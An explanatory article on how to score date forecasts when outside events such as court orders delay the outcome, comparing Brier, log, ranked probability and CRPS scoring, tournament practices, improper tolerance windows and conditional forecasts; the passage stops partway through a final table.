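# How to score forecasts whose dates slip for outside reasons

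## What a date forecast claims and why its date can slip

A date forecast is a prediction of when an event will happen. Hydrologists make them for flood peaks, engineers for machine part failures, insurers for the next claim on a policy, and some researchers for the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. The best date forecasts give probabilities across a range of possible dates, though the public usually hears a single year. If the event happens after the forecast date, the slip is the time between the two.

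Some slips are outside delays, meaning that their cause was not in the forecaster's model of the process, such as a strike, a war, a court order or a deliberate pause. Outside delays make a forecast hard to judge, partly because a forecaster who names a date asserts more than one thing. The forecaster can point out that everything went as expected until somebody stopped the work, but the people who relied on the date can answer that it was wrong.

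### The claims inside a date

Someone who forecasts that a power plant will open in year 3 assumes three things. The first is that the plant will open. The second is that it will be built through a particular process (permits, foundations, turbines, a grid connection) at a particular speed, which together give the date. The third is that nothing outside the process will interrupt it. Each assumption can fail separately. If the builders abandon the design and buy a finished plant from another company, the date may be right even though the forecaster was wrong about the process. If something outside the process interrupts it, the plant can open late even though every stage takes exactly as long as expected.

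People tend to leave the assumption of no interruption unstated. In *Provisoes*, the philosopher Hempel (1988) called this sort of assumption a "proviso", meaning that only the factors already taken into account are at work in the case at hand. His example was two bar magnets hanging on threads near each other. According to the theory of magnetism, they should swing into a straight line, but a strong air current or another magnetic field would spoil the prediction, and nothing in the theory rules those out. Astronomers who calculate planetary orbits from Newton's laws must likewise assume that no forces act on the planets apart from their mutual gravity.

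A forecaster can allow for outside disturbances by making the prediction probabilistic. Hempel doubted that this works for theories, because the theory of magnetism contains nothing about how often air currents occur. A construction schedule likewise contains nothing about how often judges halt construction, but a forecaster can look up how many similar plants ended up in court and add that risk to the schedule. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the plant will open by the end of year 3 has left 20% for everything that might prevent it, including court orders they never thought of. This makes it harder to plead surprise afterwards.

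The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper separated conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). To get a prophecy from a conditional prediction, one has to add the claim that the conditions hold. Popper thought this was possible over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", like the solar system, which is why astronomers can date eclipses. He was criticizing grand theories of history, and his standard is too strict for someone who only wants decent odds on a building project. But his distinction also applies to date forecasts, because an outside delay shows that the claim about the conditions was false and doesn't refute "if X, then Y".

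### What a single year leaves out

Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for an event peak at 25% in year 2 and then decline slowly, so that the total passes 50% during year 4 and reaches 80% at the end of year 6. If a journalist asks for a date, the forecaster can honestly give year 2, the most likely year (the mode); year 4, the median, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened; or year 6, a deadline the forecaster expects to hold four times out of five. If the event then happens in year 5, the same beliefs look three years too early, one year too early or safely on time, depending on which date the journalist published. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, newspapers mixed two of these kinds of date when they covered the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), comparing its authors'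 most likely year with their later medians.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how misleading scores can be when nobody specifies which summary, such as a mean or a median, forecasters should report. He simulated a volatile asset price and three people forecasting it. A statistician knew how the simulation generated the prices and always reported the correct mean. An optimist forecast 5 every day, and a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, because she reported the mean and the median is what minimises expected absolute error. The optimist had the lowest average relative error (the size of the miss divided by the forecast).

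Gneiting recommends that the forecaster and the scorer agree in advance on either the summary or the formula. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) shows how to estimate the summary from a series of past forecasts and outcomes when they did not agree. This is of little use for events that happen only once, such as the opening of a plant or the arrival of a technology.

### Scoring, proper scoring and calibration

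Probabilities over dates avoid this ambiguity, but they have to be scored differently. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. Here, lower scores are better. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, illustrate the difference with 10,000 imaginary products from an assembly line, each of which fails after a random number of months. One forecaster, HighInfoHannah, has good information about each product and turns it into correct probabilities. Another, PessimisticPenny, has the same information but expects failures too soon. Two proper rules ranked Hannah first. An improper rule, which credits forecasters in direct proportion to the probability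 density they placed on the actual failure time, ranked Penny above Hannah. That rule rewards forecasters for putting too much probability on the most likely failure times, which Penny's error happened to do.

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance should occur. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one late plant can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecaster useful. The same experiment includes LowInfoLucy, who knows only how long the products last in general and gives the same spread of dates for each one. Her probabilities match the frequencies over the whole batch, but she scores far worse than Hannah because Hannah can tell a product that is about to fail from one with months left.

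### Why events come late

The simplest reason a date slips is that the work took longer than the forecaster expected. *Two U.S. Offshore Wind Projects Reach Milestones* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes long delays at Vineyard Wind, an offshore wind farm in Massachusetts, after a turbine blade shattered in July 2024 and a manufacturing defect was discovered. Faulty parts are a normal hazard of building wind farms, so a forecaster who left no room for them had a poor model of the work.

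An outside cause can also stop a process that was going to plan. In December 2025 the US government ordered five offshore wind projects, including Vineyard Wind, to stop construction, citing national security. Knowledge of blades and installation ships would not have led anyone to expect that. Vineyard Wind therefore had both kinds of trouble, and a forecaster could not fairly blame all of its delay on the government.

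An interruption does not always push a project past its forecast date, either. The nearby Revolution Wind project had to stop work twice, in August and December 2025, and both times federal judges let it resume. WBUR (2025), reporting the ruling against the August order, said the wind farm was 80% complete at the time of that order and due to deliver power from 2026. It began doing so in March 2026. The December order therefore made no difference to a forecast of "2026" based on that report, though it might have affected one for a particular month.

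A forecast can also delay the event it predicts by changing what people do. For example, when someone announces that a plant will open in year 3, its opponents may realise how little time they have and go to court sooner than they otherwise would. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any sufficiently authoritative economic forecast would change the behaviour it predicted and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still be correct after it is published, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without jumps.

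A correct forecast may not exist if the probability of the event jumps as the forecast changes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised Covid-19 example. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so any number the forecaster publishes turns out wrong. Their solution is to give one forecast for a world with distancing and another for a world without it. The classical theory of scoring sets this possibility aside. Boeken and colleagues quote a 1956 paper whose author assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

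After a missed date, it can be hard to tell whether the forecast itself contributed to the delay. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which deals with prediction markets, argues that observational data cannot separate ordinary forecast error from the forecast's own effect, because they do not show what the opponents would have done if nobody had published a forecast. The same court order could be an outside delay or a reaction to the forecast, and the order itself may not show which.

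The remaining cause is a loose definition of the event, which lets its meaning change even when the forecast date does not. For example, Revolution Wind could be said to have started in March 2026, when its first electricity reached the grid, or some months later, when it was fully operational, as Connecticut Public's *A large offshore wind project in New England, Revolution Wind* (2026) reported in November. If a forecaster had said "it will start by the summer", they could count the forecast as a success and a critic could count it as a miss without either of them getting a fact wrong.

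Dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, are more likely than dates for wind farms to shift because the event being forecast has changed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a history of its members' median dates for AGI. For Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the November 2020 entry is based on a remark about when a "point of no return" would come, and the November 2023 entry on an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Because these are different events, some of the change in such a series could come from a change in what was being forecast, and a reader who sees only the dates cannot tell how much.

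### Two forecasters and a power plant

A hypothetical example separates these causes. Two forecasters give probabilities for the year in which a new power plant first delivers electricity. The plant's first output sets the date, so the definition is not open to dispute.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
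| Sceptic B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

At the end of year 2, a court orders work to stop for one year. Nothing A or B had published prompted the lawsuit. Work then resumes at the pace A had expected, and the plant delivers its first electricity in year 4. Without the order it would have done so in year 3, so the whole slip is an outside delay. The example assumes the year 3 date, which nobody could be so sure of with a real plant.

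Who forecast better?

A seems to have understood the plant better than B. A's most likely opening year was year 3, when the builders would have finished without the court order. B gave 85% to the plant opening in year 5 or later or never, but it was running by year 4. B does not seem to have foreseen the court order either, at least not in the form it took, because a one-year delay to a sound project points to year 4, and B gave that year only 5%.

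A's users will see it differently. A had told them there was an 80% chance of electricity by the end of year 3. A factory owner who relied on this and cancelled an old supply contract had to find power elsewhere, which cost just as much even though a judge was responsible for the delay. B's clients kept their old contracts and had power throughout, although they may have gone on paying for supply they no longer needed once the plant opened. If the factory owner had instead asked A for a date it was 90% sure of, A would have used the same probabilities to give the end of year 4, and the plant would have opened by then.

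## What standard scoring rules charge for a late event

The simplest way to score the two power-plant forecasts is to reduce them to one yes-or-no question: will the plant deliver electricity by the end of year 3? A's probabilities for the first three years add up to 80%, and B's add up to 10%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

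Brier score = (p − o)²

The plant opened in year 4, so the outcome was 0. A scores (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 and B scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. Without the court order the plant would have opened in year 3, and the scores would have been (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 for A and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 for B. The order therefore made A's score much worse than B's, when it would otherwise have been much better.

Published Brier scores come on two scales. LessWrong's *scoring rules* explains that the most common version runs from 0 to 1, while the original 1950 version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes". On the 0-to-2 scale, A would score 1.28 and B would score 0.02, so their ranking would stay the same.

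### The cliff at the deadline

The score on a deadline question changes abruptly at the deadline. If the plant's first electricity reaches the grid an hour before midnight on the last day of year 3, A scores 0.04. If it arrives two hours later, A scores 0.64, the same as if the builders had abandoned the plant.

Forecasting sites enforce such deadlines literally. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, a public forecasting site, an event that happens after a deadline stated in the question does not count, and the deadline is one second before midnight Pacific Time unless the question says otherwise. The site can extend a question that has no deadline of its own. For example, if parties are still negotiating after an election, it moves the closing date back until the country has a leader.

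The Brier score remains proper despite the abrupt change in score at the deadline, so a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening by then still gets the best expected score by reporting 80%. But the score doesn't reflect how late the event was. Measuring that requires scoring forecasts for more than one date.

### Scoring the whole table

The Brier score extends to several possible outcomes by adding up the squared errors over all of them. Applied to the five columns of the power-plant table, with year 4 as the outcome, it gives:

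A: 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.50² + (0.10 − 1)² + 0.10² = 1.12

B: 0.02² + 0.03² + 0.05² + (0.05 − 1)² + 0.85² = 1.63

A now scores better. Both gave year 4 a low probability, but B also put 85% on a single wrong column, and squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones.

The log score uses only the probability given to what happened:

Log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

A gave year 4 a probability of 0.10 and scores −ln 0.10 = 2.30. B gave it 0.05 and scores −ln 0.05 = 3.00. A wins again, this time only because 10% is more than 5%. The log score does not depend on how either forecaster distributed the remaining probability.

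Neither of these rules uses the order of the years. Shuffle the columns and the scores stay the same, so A gets no credit for having put 50% on the year next to the right one. The ranked probability score does use the order. For each year k, it takes the forecast probability Fₖ that the event will have happened by the end of that year, and compares it with Oₖ, which is 1 if the event had happened by then and 0 if it had not:

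Ranked probability score = Σₖ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

A's cumulative probabilities for the ends of years 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. B's are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the scores are:

A: 0.10² + 0.30² + 0.80² + (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.75

B: 0.02² + 0.05² + 0.10² + (0.15 − 1)² = 0.0004 + 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.7225 = 0.74

A and B score almost the same. The ranked probability score is the sum of the Brier scores for four deadline questions, one for the end of each year. Nearly all of A's penalty comes from "by the end of year 3?", and nearly all of B's comes from "by the end of year 4?", to which B had given only 15%.

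| Rule (lower is better) | A, opens year 4 | B, opens year 4 | A, opens year 3 | B, opens year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, "by the end of year 3?" | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Brier, five columns | 1.12 | 1.63 | 0.32 | 1.63 |
| Log score | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 1.54 |

A would have won easily under all four rules if the plant had opened in year 3. The rules give different results for year 4 because they measure different things. B's five-column Brier score and log score are the same for both years, since B gave each year 5%. B's ranked score is half as large for year 4 as for year 3, because the later opening is closer to where B had put most of the probability.

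Of the three rules that use the whole table, only the ranked probability score penalizes A more for a long slip than for a short one. If the court had stopped work for three years, A's ranked score would have risen from 0.75 to 1.55. A's log score would still have been 2.30 and A's five-column Brier score 1.12, because A gave the last column the same 10% as year 4.

A third forecaster who knew nothing about the plant and gave every column 20% would have beaten the other two on every rule that uses the whole table. For a year 4 opening, that forecaster's ranked score is 0.60, the five-column Brier score is 0.80 and the log score is 1.61. A single outcome can favour almost anyone, so this result doesn't show that ignorance improves forecasts. Under proper rules, honest and better-informed forecasters are only guaranteed to do better on average.

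### What each extra month costs

Most events don't happen in tidy yearly columns. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the same idea to every possible moment. If F(s) is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by time s, and it actually happens at time t, then:

CRPS = ∫ F(s)² ds up to time t, plus ∫ (1 − F(s))² ds after it

Taggart and colleagues give an equivalent formula that is easier to picture:

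CRPS = E|T − t| − ½ E|T − T′|

Here T and T′ are two dates drawn independently from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's dates and the actual date. The second term reduces the penalty for forecasts that express uncertainty by spreading probability over a wider range of dates.

To apply this to the plant, suppose that it can open only at the end of a year and that the last column means year 5. A's dates are on average 1.30 years from year 4, and subtracting the allowance of 0.55 for their spread leaves 0.75 years. B's dates are on average 1.02 years away, and subtracting an allowance of 0.28 leaves 0.74 years. These results match the ranked scores but are in years. A forecast that names a single date with certainty has no spread, so its CRPS is the time between that date and the actual opening.

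If the event happens slightly later, F² replaces (1 − F)² over the added time, so the score changes at a rate of 2F − 1. Delay therefore improves a forecaster's score before their median date and worsens it afterward. A gave the plant an 80% chance of opening by the end of year 3, so the first year of delay after that worsened A's score by 0.6. A second year would have worsened it by another 0.8, because A gave a 90% chance of opening by the end of year 4. B gave only a 10% chance of opening by the end of year 3, so the first year of delay improved B's score by 0.8. The effect is proportional to the length of a short delay, so two hours barely change the score.

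The CRPS is awkward for dates in two ways. First, if a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the plant will never open, F levels off at 0.95, so once the plant has opened the score grows by 0.05² a year forever unless the scorer sets a cutoff date. Second, the CRPS measures the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, so a confident forecaster gets a one-year penalty for a one-year slip whether the forecast was for 3 years ahead or 30. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out this use of absolute distance in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, and examine how transforming the numbers first affects the scores of epidemic forecasts. Anyone who thinks a one-year slip is a worse mistake in the 3-year forecast could score the logarithm of the waiting time instead, which gives a penalty of 0.29 for a slip from 3 to 4 years and 0.03 for a slip from 30 to 31.

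### How the choice of bins changes the winner

The tie between A and B depends on where the columns begin and end. If the last column had been "year 4 or later, or never", B would have had 90% in the correct column and a ranked score of 0.01, against 0.74 for A. B would also have had the better log and Brier scores.

If the table had combined years 3 and 4 into one column, A would have had 60% in the correct column and a ranked score of 0.11, compared with 0.73 for B. The court order would hardly have mattered, because the opening would have fallen in that column with or without it.

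Extending the table also worsens B's score. If B thought the plant would probably never open and gave year 5 only 5%, a fifth deadline at the end of year 5 would add 0.64 to B's ranked score and at most 0.01 to A's. B ties with A only because the original table's last deadline is the end of year 4.

All of these versions are proper, and each divides the future reasonably. The scorer still has to choose one before the outcome is known, because someone who already knows that the plant opened in year 4 can decide which forecast scores best by moving a boundary.

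### How forecasting tournaments score dates

Scoring rules that account for the order of outcomes date from at least 1969, when E. S. Epstein published a scoring system for ranked categories. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009) cite his system in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* and observe that the rules people normally used ignored order. They construct families of strictly proper rules that are sensitive to distance and can also measure a forecast against a baseline the scorer chooses.

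From 2011 to 2015 the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme, in which the Good Judgment Project and other teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, analysed 76 of the questions, of which 21% had ordered answers. For these they used an ordered Brier score that follows Jose, Nau and Winkler. It is the ranked probability score divided by the number of boundaries between answers, so that a question with five date ranges doesn't outweigh one with three. On this score A gets 0.19 and B 0.18. If two forecasters give the right answer the same probability, the one who put more of the remainder on neighbouring answers will generally score better.

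GJ Open still uses an "ordered categorical scoring rule" for questions with three or more date ranges, because the ordinary Brier score gives no more credit for a near miss than for a large one.

Tournaments have a further problem because forecasters can update while a question is open. GJ Open scores each day's forecast and averages the days on which the forecaster had one standing. But a question about whether an event will happen by a deadline closes early if the event happens, which gives the early days more weight when the answer is yes. Suppose a question runs for two years, and a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening at the end of the first year and no chance afterwards. Forecasting 50% in the first year and 0% in the second gives an expected average Brier score of 0.19. Forecasting 67% in the first year instead gives a better score, 0.17. The averaging rewards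 forecasters for making early events sound more likely than they believe. Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* lists GJ Open's scoring rule as an example of an improper one.

Metaculus, another public forecasting site, deals with this by averaging in a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. That question can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so without the zeros, forecasters could gain by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

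For date questions, Metaculus asks for a curve over the possible dates and takes the logarithm of the curve's height at the date the event happened. (Metaculus reverses the sign, so higher is better there.) It adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 under every curve to prevent extreme scores. The Baseline score compares the forecaster with a flat curve, which scores zero, and the Peer score compares the forecaster with everyone else who answered.

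This rule gives no credit for being close to the right date. A forecaster whose curve has a sharp peak in year 3 and almost nothing in year 4 gets close to the minimum score if the plant opens in year 4, and would get the same if it opened ten years later but still inside the question's range. A broad curve does better because some of it lies over the later date. If the event falls beyond the end of the range, Metaculus scores only the total probability the forecaster put there, as if the question had been "will it be later than this?", so the score again changes abruptly at the edge of the range. If A and B had spread their probability evenly within each year, A's curve would have been twice as high as B's when the plant opened. Both would have had negative Baseline scores because their curves were lower than the flat curve at that point.

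Metaculus says it prefers log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. The log score punishes overconfidence about such events much more heavily than the Brier score. If the opening happens in year 4, a forecaster who gave that year 1% gets a log score of 4.6, and one who gave it 0.1% gets 6.9. If each had put the rest on year 3, their five-column Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 1.96 and 2.00. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, calls Brier scoring one of many reasonable measures for near-term geopolitical events, and accepts that studying rare disasters may need something closer to the log score. Outside delays are often individually unlikely, so the choice of scoring rule matters a good deal for forecasters who left them out.

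### The double penalty for a storm at the wrong hour

Weather forecasters have long known that a near miss can score worse than a forecast of no event. Suppose a forecaster predicts a storm at 3 p.m. and it arrives at 5 p.m. Scored hour by hour, the forecast is wrong twice, because it predicted a storm at 3 that didn't come and no storm at 5, when one did. With 1 for a storm and 0 for none, the squared errors add up to 2. A forecast of no storm at all gets a better score of 1, even though it gave no warning.

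*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces the description of this "double penalty" to a 2008 paper by Ebert and notes that it applies to shifts in time as well as space. The five-column Brier score has the same defect. If the plant opens in year 4, a forecaster who was certain of year 3 scores 2, the same as one who was certain of year 1.

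Squared error encourages forecasters to hedge by smoothing their forecasts. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains why weather models trained to minimise it produce weather that is too smooth. Suppose a quantity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of it has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is 1 + σ² − 2ρσ, which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast that varies as much as the truth has an error of 1, the same as predicting the average every time. Halving the forecast's standard deviation reduces the error to 0.75.

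This is a defect for a weather map, because real storms have edges. But an unsure forecaster of dates should spread probability over several years, and doing so doesn't imply that the plant will partly open in each of them. The double penalty is mainly a reason not to score single dates, or unordered columns, in a way that gives no credit for a near miss.

Meteorologists have reduced the penalty with neighbourhood methods, which average both the forecast and the observations over a surrounding area or period before comparing them. A storm two hours late then counts as a hit, or nearly one, if the neighbourhood is wide enough. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) compares two of these methods by varying one kind of error at a time and finding the value that gives the best score. It recommends the Brier Divergence Skill Score for people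 who care whether a forecast gets the overall frequency of events right.

### Does a tolerance window keep the rule proper?

The equivalent for dates is a tolerance window, which counts a forecast as right if the event came within, say, a year of the predicted date. If the forecast is a set of probabilities, the scorer adds up the probability inside the window around the actual date and takes the log score of the total. This method has been tried on a large scale, and the resulting scoring rule was improper.

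The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the FluSight competition, in which teams forecast the influenza season, including the weeks when it will begin and peak. As *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes, if the peak came in week 10, the scorers added the probabilities a team had given to weeks 9, 10 and 11 and took the logarithm of the sum. The aim was sensible, because a week either way makes little difference to a hospital.

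Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed how a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose you are sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5, with equal chances. An honest forecast puts all of its probability inside the window if the peak comes in week 4, but only two thirds if it comes in week 3 or 5. If you instead claim to be certain of week 4, all of your probability is inside the window in all three cases. Lower scores are better, and the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.27, while the falsely certain one gets a perfect 0.

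The window moves with the outcome, so probability placed on week 4 gets full credit if the peak falls in any of three weeks. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by concentrating probability where the windows overlap. This can change which week the forecast shows as most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of a peak in week 2 and smaller chances of later weeks, but gets the best expected score by putting about 91% on week 3.

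Bracher also tried this on real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos had submitted for the 2016/17 season. Adjusting them to exploit the rule improved the average score on all seven quantities the team had forecast, including the starting week (from 0.39 to 0.33) and the peak week (from 0.48 to 0.43). He strongly doubted that any team had exploited the rule on purpose, but thought it could happen by accident, because teams often tune their models to the score the organisers use. From the 2019/20 season, FluSight counted only the correct bin, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's criticism and the exchange that followed.

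Someone defending a late forecast would want a one-sided window, which forgives only lateness, but this rule rewards forecasters for naming dates that are too early. Suppose the scorer adds the probability for the actual year to the probability for the year before it. When the plant opens in year 4, A has 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 and scores 0.51, while B has 0.10 and scores 2.30. If the last column stands for year 5, A's expected score from an honest report is 0.86. If A knows the rule in advance, A can lower that to 0.75 by reporting 15%, 50%, 20%, 15% and 0% for years 1 to 5. That report names year 2 as the most likely year, although A believes it is year 3.

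A scorer can give credit for near misses and still use a proper rule. One way is to use wide columns with fixed edges, such as "years 3 and 4", though the score still drops sharply at the edges. More generally, *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* notes that scorers who use neighbourhood methods must compare the smoothed quantities with a proper rule. The ranked probability score and the CRPS give partial credit without any window. So does the interval score, which adds the width of the forecaster's stated range to a penalty that grows the further the outcome falls outside that range. The CDC and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of the pandemic, later switched to the interval score, according to *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022).

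### The case for ignoring causes

None of these formulas accounts for why an event was late. They use only the probabilities and the date, so they score a delay caused by a court order the same as an equally long delay caused by a cracked turbine. A strict scorer would say this is correct.

A's forecast was unconditional, so the 20% left over after year 3 had to cover court orders too. If A's numbers described only the building work, they omitted the risk of outside delays. If A had allowed for a 20% chance of a one-year stoppage by moving a fifth of each year's probability one year later, the table would have read 8%, 18%, 44%, 18% and 12%. With the plant opening in year 4, A's ranked score would have been 0.58 instead of 0.75. Had it opened in year 3, the change would have worsened A's score by only 0.03. A could have made this adjustment without foreseeing the lawsuit, just by knowing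 that plants sometimes get held up.

Excusing outside delays afterwards would also reward forecasters who ignore the risk of them. In a hypothetical group of ten similar plants, eight open by the deadline and two are held up in court. A careful forecaster gives each plant 80%, and a reckless one who never thinks about courts gives each 99%. Over all ten plants, the careful forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16 and the reckless one's is 0.20. If the two court cases are dropped as unfair, the averages become 0.04 and 0.0001, so the careful forecaster looks worse for having correctly allowed for lawsuits.

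Excluding a forecast because an outside event delayed the outcome resembles a problem in public discussions of forecasts, which tend to concentrate on extreme events such as crashes and disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows that choosing which forecasts to judge by what happened conflicts with the theory behind the scoring rules and can discredit skilful forecasters. Excuses remove the dramatic outcomes instead of keeping only those, but they also select forecasts by outcome. People rarely ask to exclude a successful forecast because a threatened strike was called off at the last minute.

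The strict scorer need not think badly of A, either. A's own numbers implied a one-in-five chance of scoring 0.64 on the deadline question, so one such score is little reason to doubt A's skill. Metaculus likewise warns against reading much into scores on individual questions and considers only totals over many questions interesting.

The strict position is weakest on that last point. Strict scoring works well for someone with a hundred forecasts about unrelated plants, because the effects of lawsuits average out. With one plant, A and B get nearly identical ranked scores for very different mistakes, so comparing them would be little help to someone choosing an adviser on how long turbines take to install. The strict scorer can reply that A agreed to forecast a date, and that dates depend on courts as well as turbines. If A had wanted to be scored only on the turbines, A could have said beforehand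 that the forecast would be void if a court stopped the work.

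## Conditions stated in advance

A conditional forecast is scored like any other, but only if a stated condition holds. The forecaster first names the condition, for example that no court or government agency will stop construction of the plant before the end of year 3, and then gives probabilities for the opening date assuming the condition holds. If the condition fails, the forecast is void, even if the plant opens on time.

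If A had attached this condition to the power-plant table, the court order at the end of year 2 would have voided the whole forecast. A would have avoided the score of 0.64 on the deadline question, but would also have received no score for judging the builders' pace correctly.

Voiding keeps a proper rule proper as long as the forecast can't affect whether the condition holds. If the condition has probability c, the forecaster's expected penalty is c multiplied by the expected penalty in the cases where the condition holds. Since the forecast can't change c, the forecaster does best by reporting what they actually believe will happen if the condition holds.

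### How platforms void a question

A conditional question on GJ Open asks whether an event will happen if some condition occurs. If the condition doesn't occur, the site voids the question.

Metaculus asks about both possibilities at once by joining a "parent" question to a "child" question. In the example from *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent is whether Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child is whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters gave Alphabet's fall a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. In the second case, Metaculus would discard the 56% and score the 44% like any yes-or-no forecast. Metaculus later let forecasters enter a full probability curve for each answer to the parent question, which suits dates better than a single deadline does.

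Betting markets can do the same by refunding bets when a stated condition isn't met. In *Policy Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) described bets on war that would be called off if Bill Clinton lost the coming presidential election. Their price would estimate the probability of war if he won. Similarly, a contract could pay $1 if the plant opens on time and refund the buyer if a court stops the work. Someone who thinks the plant has an 80% chance of opening on time if no court stops the work would expect to break even by paying 80 cents. The risk of a court order doesn't affect that price, because the buyer would get the 80 cents back.

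Hanson also showed how to avoid the refunds. Traders exchange contracts that each pay $1 if one combination of events happens, such as "no stoppage and on time". If that contract costs 56 cents, and a package that pays $1 whenever there is no stoppage costs 70 cents, traders are giving the plant a 56/70, or 80%, chance of opening on time if there is no stoppage.

Platforms sometimes void questions that stated no condition, so a forecaster who leaves a condition unstated is relying on somebody else's discretion. Metaculus annuls a question if the facts are clear but events have overturned one of its key assumptions, even if nobody wrote that assumption down. It advises question writers to specify in advance what happens if an assumption fails, but accepts that they can't anticipate everything. According to *Market details*, an early guide to the betting site Manifold, the creator of a market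 could cancel it and reverse every trade, including profitable sales. A guide to Polymarket, another betting site, describes a stricter policy. The site refunded losses on a market about a Supreme Court ruling because the market had opened too late to resolve "yes", but it generally gives no refunds when people dispute what a question meant.

### What it costs to ignore interruptions

Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that nobody stops work on a plant before the end of year 3. Without a stoppage, the plant has a 0.8 chance of opening by then. With one it has a 0.2 chance, because some stoppages are short. The unconditional forecast is:

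0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

A forecaster who ignores interruptions and says 0.8 has an expected Brier score of:

0.62 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.38 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.268

For a forecaster who says 0.62, it is:

0.62 × (0.62 − 1)² + 0.38 × (0.62 − 0)² = 0.236

The difference of 0.032 is the square of 0.18, the distance between the two forecasts. It would be hard to notice in a short record. The forecaster who says 0.8 gets the better score whenever the plant opens on time, which happens in 62% of cases.

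A forecast of 0.8 is correct if the question is about uninterrupted plants. A forecaster who states that condition expects a Brier score of 0.16 if it holds. This doesn't make them more skilled than the forecaster who said 0.62, who also had to allow for the chance that someone would stop the work. Scorers should compare conditional forecasts only with others made under the same condition.

### Publishing three numbers

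A forecaster should publish the conditional forecast (0.8), the probability of the condition (0.7) and the unconditional forecast (0.62). Someone who wants to know how fast the builders work can use the 0.8. The factory owner deciding whether to cancel an old supply contract needs the 0.62, because the factory will need electricity even if the condition fails and the conditional forecast is void.

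Readers can also use the three numbers to calculate the forecast for an interrupted plant, which is (0.62 − 0.56) / 0.3 = 0.2, and to catch contradictions. If the first two numbers are 0.8 and 0.7, the third, the unconditional forecast, must be between 0.56 and 0.86, so 0.5 would be a mistake.

The Brier scores for the three forecasts depend on what went wrong:

| What happens | Chance | 0.8 if no stoppage | 0.7 for no stoppage | 0.62 overall |
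|---|---|---|---|---|
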